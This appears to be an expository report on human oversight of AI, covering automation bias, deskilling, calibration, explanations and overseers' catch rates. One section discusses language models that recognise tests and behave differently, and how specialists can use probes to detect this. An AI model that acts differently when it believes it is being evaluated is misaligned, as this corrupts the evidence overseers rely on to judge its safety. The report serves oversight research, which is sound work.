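Teaching typical errors can also help, though not always in the expected way. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the faults of AI-generated images, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. The analysts judged one set of 40 images before the lesson and another set of 40 after it. Some saw the sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty would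 not look like learning.

Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points. Most of the gain came from real photographs, which analysts had often mistaken for fakes. Accuracy rose by 14 points on these and by 4 points on AI-generated images, though the smaller rise could easily have been due to chance. If the fakes represent errors an overseer should catch, the lesson reduced false alarms but may not have raised the catch rate. That is still useful, and a better result than in several earlier studies, where training made people more suspicious of real images.

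The analysts took the second test immediately, so the experiment gives no evidence on how long the benefit lasts. The estimated gain was smallest for those with more than a year's experience in digital forensics, although each experience group had only about ten people. Lessons about particular faults lose value when newer image generators stop producing those faults.

Doctors could still be misled by bad advice after a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers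 put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians given flawed recommendations also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases versus 90.5%. These figures cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so they don't measure how often physicians caught the flawed advice.

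Sánchez points out that every physician had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse.

A much more favourable claim about training has the same weakness. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's announcement of a talk, attributes a 27.5-percentage-point rise in diagnostic accuracy to an AI literacy programme. But Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered what appears to be the same trial with a different comparison. All the doctors were to have at least ten hours of training, and the groups would differ only in their access to ChatGPT-4o. If it is the same trial, the rise would measure how much ChatGPT-4o helped trained doctors, and the effect of the training would be unknown.

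*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, tested whether trained doctors do better with a prompt at the moment of decision. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour, derived from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial doesn't show which cue helped, but the result suggests that case-specific warnings can reduce the errors that remain after training.

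### Automation removes the practice that overseers need

Skills learned in training can also fade. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this more likely. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any job where a person supervises a machine that now does the work.

It starts from the designer's belief that people are unreliable, which leads the designer to automate most of the task. The operator must still monitor the machine and take control when it fails. Failures tend to involve unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than before, but no longer does the routine work that maintained it. After years of monitoring an automated process, an experienced operator may no longer be experienced at controlling it.

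Knowledge, like manual skill, fades without practice. People recall it more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, and Bainbridge also warned that later generations would not have the skills they relied on. In radiology, the equivalent would be a trainee who has never read scans without software and so never learned to find what it misses.

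Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She proposed that operators regularly take hands-on control or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators need general strategies for diagnosing problems as well as drills for known failures.

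### Have doctors lost skill?

A Polish study published in 2025 seemed to confirm Bainbridge's argument. Four centres had introduced AI software that highlights possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

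Sánchez calls this an early signal and gives several reasons for caution. The study wasn't randomized, so the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods. The season or some other trend could also have affected detection, and three months is too short to show that a loss lasts. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may just have become used to on-screen prompts and searched less carefully without them, which would call for a different remedy from retraining.

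A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates in the first and last phases were almost the same. The six experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%).

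The Norwegian result weakens the evidence for deskilling without refuting the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points, close to what Budzyń and colleagues found. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding small growths, where AI seems to help substantially. The experienced doctors detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

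Deskilling is therefore plausible but unproven in colonoscopy. The Polish study was the only direct clinical evidence of it that Sánchez's search found. Hospitals can still measure how well their doctors perform without AI, but doctors who regularly practise on patients without it may miss more adenomas. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Where AI helps that much, practising on recorded cases would be safer than withholding AI from patients.

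### What reactor operators and airline pilots must do

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation don't rely on experience to preserve rarely used skills. The table compares the main US rules, as they stood in 2025, with the EU AI Act. The nuclear rules come from Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, and the aviation rules from Parts 61 and 121 of the Federal Aviation Administration's.

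| | Reactor operator | Airline pilot | Overseer under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry standard | A licence for a particular plant, after a medical examination, written exam and operating test | An airline transport certificate, normally after 1,500 flight hours, and a rating for the aircraft type | "Necessary" competence and training |
| Simulator practice before qualifying | No fixed hours; at least five significant control manipulations, on the plant or a simulator | At least 10 hours in a preparatory course, plus training on the aircraft type | No requirement |
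| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | Three take-offs and landings every 90 days | No requirement |
| Requalification | An operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years | For captains, a proficiency check every year, with another check or simulator training at six months | No requirement |

A reactor operator who works fewer shifts than required must complete at least 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Airlines face the problem Bainbridge described, because autopilots do much of the flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand.

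### What carries over to AI?

The most useful lesson for AI is to test overseers' performance, because attending a course is poor evidence that someone can catch an error. A deployer could require overseers to work through difficult cases, including some where the system is wrong, before they start and at regular intervals afterwards. It could also require a minimum amount of work done without the system, using past cases if necessary. Just as a reactor operator's licence covers one plant, an overseer's qualification should cover a particular AI system and lapse when an update changes how that system behaves.

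Other features of licensing transfer less well. A reactor simulator imitates a plant that changes slowly in design and runs on physics that engineers understand. A provider can replace an AI model within months, and nobody has a complete list of the ways the new one will fail. Many faults in a plant also set off alarms, whereas an AI system can produce a silent defect, an error that no warning or failed check reveals. An overseer therefore needs practice noticing problems as well as responding to them.

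In some jobs it is also hard to know what the right answer was. A simulator instructor knows which fault the trainee should have found, but an employer may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have done well. Exercises for hiring managers are easier to mark if they use clear mistakes, such as a garbled transcript or a missed qualification.

The cost of training is another obstacle. Training a reactor operator often takes more than a year, which makes sense for a nuclear plant but not for a small firm that uses AI to sort job applications. Aviation's good safety record also doesn't prove that licensing would improve AI oversight, because aircraft design, air traffic control and accident investigation contribute to that record too.

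Official guidance on AI oversight is less demanding. In a non-binding guide to Article 14 of the AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends training everyone who interacts with a high-risk system. The training should cover the design measures taken to comply with the Act, the system's monitoring interfaces, and how the organisation governs the system and manages its risks. Overseers should also understand the work the system supports, which comes close to knowledge of the subject. AESIA also recommends assessing what people have learned and paying special attention to training when a new version arrives.

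AESIA recommends countering automation bias with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how people respond. In its insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. The exercise tests knowledge of the subject, resistance to automation bias and skill in intervening.

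AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because planting them in live use could cause real mistakes. It does not specify training hours, a professional qualification or a pass mark, so each hospital would have to decide how many wrong doses a doctor must catch before overseeing real patients' pumps.

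## What should overseers be shown about a model's behaviour?

A doctor who can recognise an unsuitable insulin dose still needs to see the blood values that make it unsuitable. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can monitor successfully only if the relevant information is available, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly.

Each of these can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the head-scan software has become less accurate since the hospital bought a new scanner, but the evidence is in logs that only the developer can open. Even an alert radiologist can't see it. Sometimes the information is on the screen and people overlook it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a wordy display of an AI agent's steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people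 programming with an agent, some participants saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. With the developer's logs, the radiologist would have the information but could easily miss the relevant line among thousands. A deployer therefore has to choose what to show, and each option can mislead differently.

| Information | Where it comes from | What it can mislead about |
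|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Developers count the correct outputs on a set of test cases | The case at hand, and people unlike those in the test |
| Confidence score | The model's own calculations | The chance that the output is right |
| Explanation by input features | A program estimates how much each input, such as age or part of an image, affected the output | Whether the output is right, since a wrong output can have a plausible explanation |
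| Counterfactual explanation | A program searches for a small change to the input that would have changed the output | What would happen in the real world if that change occurred |
| Similar past cases | A program groups past cases and counts how often the model was right in each group | Cases that differ in some way the grouping ignores |
| Drift chart | A program plots inputs, outputs or errors over time | Problems in small groups, which an average can hide |
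| Written reasoning | A language model generates it before giving its answer | What actually led to the answer |

A counterfactual explanation might be that a lender's software would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €3,000 more a year. Such explanations can expose faults. If changing only the applicant's postcode reverses a refusal, the loan officer has good reason to investigate. But the explanation describes the software, so it is not evidence that a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay. Many other changes could have reversed the decision, and the one shown may not be the most important.

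Drift charts suit the people who watch a system across many cases. Suppose the head-scan software is right about 90% of scans, and its accuracy then falls to 70% for the tenth of patients who go through the new scanner. Overall accuracy falls only to 88% (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70), which could pass for ordinary variation. A separate line for each scanner would show the drop clearly. Charts of errors also lag, because the hospital may need weeks to find out which outputs were wrong. A chart of inputs avoids this delay, but a change in the mix of patients doesn't always make the software less accurate.

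### When does 90% confidence mean 90%?

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 outputs, and 150 of them are right. Its accuracy is 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. An overseer who trusted the stated confidence would expect 20 errors, but there are 50.

The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, averages the gaps across confidence levels, weighting each level by its number of outputs. Suppose the same system gives another 300 outputs a confidence of 60%, and 180 of them are right, so there is no gap at that level. The calibration error is then (200 × 15 + 300 × 0) ÷ 500, or 6 points. This average makes the problem look less serious than the 15-point gap among the outputs that an overseer is most likely to approve without close checking. A deployer should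 therefore ask for the figures at each level as well as the average.

Poorly calibrated confidence labels can remove most of the benefit of AI advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. When right answers were labelled high and wrong ones low, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after seeing the advice. When the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong answers labelled high confidence and reject right answers labelled low confidence.

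The size of the difference is probably specific to this experiment, because the two conditions used different puzzles and a label that points in exactly the wrong direction is worse than ordinary overconfidence. Still, a deployer that hasn't checked a system's calibration has no good reason to show overseers its confidence scores.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score is useful only if it differs between right and wrong outputs. If a system is right 80% of the time and marks every output as 80% confident, it is perfectly calibrated, but the overseer can't tell from the scores which fifth of the outputs to reject.

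### Overall accuracy or similar cases?

A plain statement of overall accuracy has the same problem. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses what physicians should know about the reliability of AI advice, using a study of 272 people that compared five ways to communicate an AI's performance. Showing people the AI's accuracy on similar past cases improved their decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

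*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same study in more detail. The participants were US adults recruited online, not physicians. They judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and working hours, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

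The researchers produced the similar-case figure by training a second, simpler model on the first model's mistakes. This second model sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about others in the same group. One of the five groups of participants had no AI, for comparison.

| What participants saw | Average share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
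| The AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| The suggestion, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The suggestion and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| The suggestion, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The confidence score helped about as much as the similar-case figure, so the study supports giving overseers information about the particular case but gives little reason to prefer either format.

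It also gives less support to error detection than the averages suggest. The researchers chose the eight people the AI got wrong so that the similar-case figure and the confidence score were both suitably low for four of them and both misleadingly high for the other four. Participants who saw the similar-case figure had 45% lower odds of following wrong advice than those who saw only the suggestion when the figure was low, but 88% higher odds when it was high. With the confidence score, the odds were 39% lower when the score was low and nearly three times as high when it was high. Across all eight errors, neither display significantly changed how often participants followed wrong advice, and most of the benefit came from participants accepting more of the right advice.

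Gurney and colleagues describe the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. But in Behzad and colleagues' results, it made people more likely to follow the AI in those cases. The effect may have been smaller than that of a confidence score, though the difference was not significant. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, trained physicians did better with traffic-light ratings and a benchmark score, which is more direct evidence that warnings about particular cases can help doctors.

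Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the AI any better, so asking overseers whether they find a display informative is a poor way to test whether it improves their decisions.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

In several recent experiments, explanations led people to accept correct outputs more often but did not help them reject wrong ones more often, although an explanation could in principle expose the fault in a wrong output.

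Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Participants received advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the cars, and half also read a written explanation of the advice. Those who read explanations accepted right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

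Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, mainly because people followed the AI more and it was usually right. Even the best of the four groups made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, and its members would have done better by accepting every output. Across the experiment, people rejected about two correct outputs for every wrong one.

The same experiment also tested the effect of showing people the two assessments that the AI combined into its advice, one of the car's photographs and one of its specifications. Participants who saw both assessments rejected wrong advice less often than those who saw only the combined advice (35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9%). The drop came entirely from cars on which the two assessments agreed. People took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its assessments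 agreed. In a real system, agreement may be informative, but the deployer should check that before displaying it.

Explanations can also lead people to check less of the evidence themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when an explanation justified the verdict, 32.1% when it described the AI's reasons for uncertainty, and 35.5% when there was no explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, but 83% of people without explanations opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

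A language model's written reasoning does not always faithfully record how the model reached its answer, according to research cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). It is especially tempting to trust because it looks like such a record. Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates eight difficult maths and science problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems.

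| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, written reasoning makes people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. But in these results it increased acceptance of correct answers only, and people accepted about 54% of wrong answers with or without it. People caught the most errors when they were shown arguments for and against an answer, but each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a seven-point difference between groups could be chance.

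A larger experiment gives better support for showing both sides. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal social media posts and choose the German legal provision that each post broke. One version of the AI assistant suggested a single provision and justified it. Another set out arguments for and against several provisions and recommended none. When the AI was wrong, people with the second version chose the right provision more often, and their mistakes tended to be closer to the correct answer. People decided faster with the single suggestion when it was right. The second version's advantage may come partly from the lack of a recommendation, since people had no wrong suggestion to follow.

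Some medical studies are also more favourable to explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (2025), when both people and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved people towards the right answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, but this combined measure could improve even if clinicians rejected no more errors. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and whether the AI was right had more consistent effects than explanations did.

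An explanation's effect also depends on who sees it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led people without AI experience to switch to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts misled experienced people most often (59.0%). Incorrect explanations can also make people worse at a task even after the AI is removed, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found in an experiment on recognising architectural styles.

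The mixed results make more sense if explanations help when they give people something to check. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their participants missed errors because the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice and added no new evidence about the car. Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the verdict, and all but three of their 208 participants opened some of it. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people clicked on them. This is a reason to put the applicant's recording beside the transcript, where the hiring manager can play the doubtful sentence, before spending money on an explanation of the score.

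### Designing the screen around the job

An overseer's screen also affects how she understands her job. In the four 2025 workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers. Most started regrading every answer, which they found slow and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to focus on answers where a mistake was more likely, such as those with no marks or full marks, or where it would matter more, such as those from students on the border of failing.

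The graders then sketched the screens they would have liked. They wanted to understand their role and the AI's abilities and decisions, contribute something worthwhile, and have contact with colleagues and with the AI. The researchers combined these needs with SMART, a theory of work design, to produce 12 points for designers to consider. According to SMART, good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

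Several of the sketches are easy to copy. Two groups left out the option to accept or reject each mark, so that overseers would not go back to regrading every answer. The sketches also included ways to sort answers by type or set some aside for later. The researchers also suggest showing how a change to the grading scheme would affect everyone's marks, which would help overseers see the consequences of intervening. Some graders wanted a chatty, human-like AI colleague, but the researchers warn that this could make the work more pleasant while increasing bias.

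The workshops produced paper sketches, and nobody tested whether these would help overseers catch more errors. The graders also asked for explanations and confidence scores, which have had mixed results in experiments. One grader planned to start with the marks the AI was least confident about, which is a sensible use of limited time if the scores are well calibrated. But the overconfident system described earlier would make 50 errors among the outputs it gave 90% confidence, and an overseer who started with the lowest scores might never reach them. She would have a chance of finding some if she also checked a random sample of high-confidence outputs.

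### What specialists can learn about language models

Specialists who oversee a large language model, for its provider or as outside assessors, can use evidence that would be little help to a recruiter or a doctor. Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One of the simplest is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples and then apply to activations from new examples.

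Suppose a language model scores job applications, and its written reasoning never mentions nationality. A specialist might use a probe and find that the model's activations contain information about each applicant's nationality. This would not prove that the information affects the scores, so she would alter those activations and have the model score the same applications again. If the scores changed, she would have evidence of an influence that the written reasoning left out, and could take it to someone with the power to suspend the system.

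If the scores stayed the same, she would have learned less, because the model might represent nationality in another form that the probe missed, or respond to something closely related, such as the name of a university. A probe can also pick up an accidental pattern in its training examples and raise false alarms. Probe results are therefore a reason to investigate further, but a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

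Tests provide more direct evidence of behaviour. A specialist can run a model through hundreds of scenarios, count how often it does something harmful, and identify which conditions make this more likely. But the results predict the model's behaviour in real use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Language models sometimes recognise a test, for instance because the scenario is implausibly neat or resembles published tests, and may then behave differently.

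Much of the evidence from testing can be lost when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent tests that resemble real use. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of harm is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If the model recognised 900 of the scenarios as tests, only the other 100 are good evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the limit rises to about 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. Even the 3% limit applies only if those 100 scenarios are typical of real use.

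Researchers also find it hard to measure how often a model recognises a test. A specialist can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A probe may find some of these cases. Researchers can also try to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test and rerun the scenarios. If harmful behaviour becomes more common, the original result was probably too favourable, although altering activations can disrupt a model in other ways. A specialist who reports a pass rate to the people deciding on a release should also report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether it behaved differently when it did.

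## How often do people catch an AI system's mistakes in experiments?

In several recent experiments, people's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they noticed and rejected, was between 16% and 58%. Whether that made oversight worthwhile depended on their false override rate, the share of right outputs they rejected.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out a meaningful signal from background noise. For a hiring manager, a garbled sentence in a transcript may be a signal that the applicant's score is wrong. But some applicants with accurate scores also have garbled sentences in their transcripts, so she can't treat every one as proof of an error.

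Her results depend partly on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and partly on her threshold, which is how suspicious she must be before she acts. If she lowers her threshold, she will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs. To catch more errors without doing that, she needs greater sensitivity, which might come from knowing the subject better or having the recording next to the transcript.

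Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer corrects 60% of the wrong ones but also reverses 10% of the right ones.

| | Outputs | Overseer changes | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| AI was right | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 115 |

Errors rise from 50 to 115, even though she catches most of the system's mistakes. To do more good than harm, she must make fewer than 30 false overrides, which is about 3.2% of the right outputs (30 ÷ 950). In general, oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

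false override rate < catch rate × (wrong outputs ÷ right outputs)

The limit becomes stricter as AI systems improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and she still corrects 60% of them, she must reverse fewer than 6 of the 990 right ones, or 0.6%.

A higher threshold would help her only slightly. In the standard model of signal detection, the strength of the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. With the same sensitivity, she could cut her false overrides from 10% to 1%, but she would then catch only about 21% of the errors, and the total would fall from 50 to about 49. Even the best threshold would leave about 47.

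This arithmetic treats every error as equally bad, which is often unreasonable. Suppose the 50 errors are bleeds that the head-scan software missed, and each false override is a needless urgent review. If a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a needless review, the total harm is 500 units without oversight (50 missed bleeds × 10) and 295 with it (20 missed bleeds × 10 + 95 needless reviews), so oversight is worth having despite the false alarms. A deployer should therefore decide how bad each kind of mistake is before telling overseers how suspicious to be.

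In practice, overseers can easily exceed the limit on false overrides (rejections of correct advice). In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, the limit was about 13% for participants who saw no explanations, but they rejected 30% of the correct advice.

### A diagnostic aid that slowly fails

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system gets worse. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from a simulated AI. (The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.) The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the experiment, its recommendations were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of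 the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with an image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Every AI recommendation in the last set was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's mistakes in that set. That is not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

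The participants also lowered accuracy while the system was working well. On the first ten recordings, the AI alone would have scored 90%, but participants using it scored 81%. The AI made only one mistake in that set, so they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many participants caught the mistake.

Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. These unassisted answers stayed about equally accurate, and after the first ten recordings they were more accurate than the answers people gave with the AI's help. But participants became less confident in their unassisted answers as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question their own judgment before they questioned the AI.

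The decline took place over 40 recordings in the experiment, but it might take months in a hospital. A slower or less severe fault would probably be harder to notice. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last set from the effect of the mismatched images. Unlike in the mammogram experiment, experience made no difference to the results, but only 11 participants were experienced physicians.

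### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before they can accept an AI's output. This should help them catch mistakes. A radiologist who sees the software's "no bleed" before reading the scan may look for signs that confirm it. If she reads the scan first, she has to weigh the evidence herself, and any disagreement between her answer and the software's gives her a reason to look again.

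Schlicker and colleagues cite two earlier papers with encouraging results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, and de Jong and colleagues (2025) used partial explanations for the same purpose.

However, cognitive forcing did not help with the failing heart-sound system. On the last ten recordings, all of which the AI got wrong, participants who answered first ended up with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Those who answered first often switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one.

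Cognitive forcing makes people form a judgment, but they can still abandon it, and they get no new information about whether the AI is right. The case-by-case warnings in Qazi and colleagues' trial did provide such information, which may be why they helped.

A hospital could still record doctors' first answers and track how often they differ from the AI's. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate in 26% of cases (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, they would disagree in half of cases. The hospital could spot the fault from this rise even if every doctor then changed their answer to match the AI's. Answering first may also help doctors keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, though it makes each diagnosis take longer.

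### Catch rates elsewhere in medicine

Other medical experiments have also found that people accept many errors. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. On average they reported trusting these less than the correct ones, so some participants probably accepted advice they doubted. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study in which dermatologists relied little on AI advice and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

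False statements in a long text may be especially hard to catch. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study published in September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations, or made-up information, in medical text from GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no better at finding errors that would have been more dangerous to the patient. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer errors, but clinicians wouldn't necessarily find the remaining errors more easily.

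| Task | Who checked | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last ten recordings (Schlicker and colleagues) | Physicians and final-year students | 58% |
| Short primary care cases (*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*) | Mostly nurses | 50% |
| Hard maths and science answers, shown without reasoning (Palod and colleagues) | High school graduates | 46% |
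| Used-car prices, without explanations (Mishra and colleagues) | Members of the public | 40% |
| Medical text from GPT-4o (Ashoo) | Junior clinicians | 16% |

The table is a poor guide to which people make the best overseers, because the tasks differ so much. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer is much easier than finding one false sentence in a page of text. People can also get a high catch rate by rejecting outputs often, whether or not they are wrong. For example, Palod and colleagues' participants rejected 40% of right answers too, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

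People may also reject too much of an AI system's output in real medical work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of the 57 studies it reviewed. But it also cites studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost much of their trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake, even though its overall performance was within the expected range.

### Can doctors learn from what happens to their patients?

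A doctor who can't tell at first that a recommendation is wrong might still find out later from how her patients do. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested this with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

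In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, was the difference of 50. Participants treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Their average rating was about right for the low-sensitivity group, at 51, but too high for the highly sensitive group they treated more often, at 69.5.

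In the second experiment the drug did not work, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Participants still treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

Participants' own decisions made it harder for them to see that the drug was useless, because a doctor can only see this by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the average participant treated 23 or 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, saw most of them recover, and left only six or seven untreated for comparison. If an AI's label affects whom a doctor treats, it also affects the evidence she later has for judging the label.

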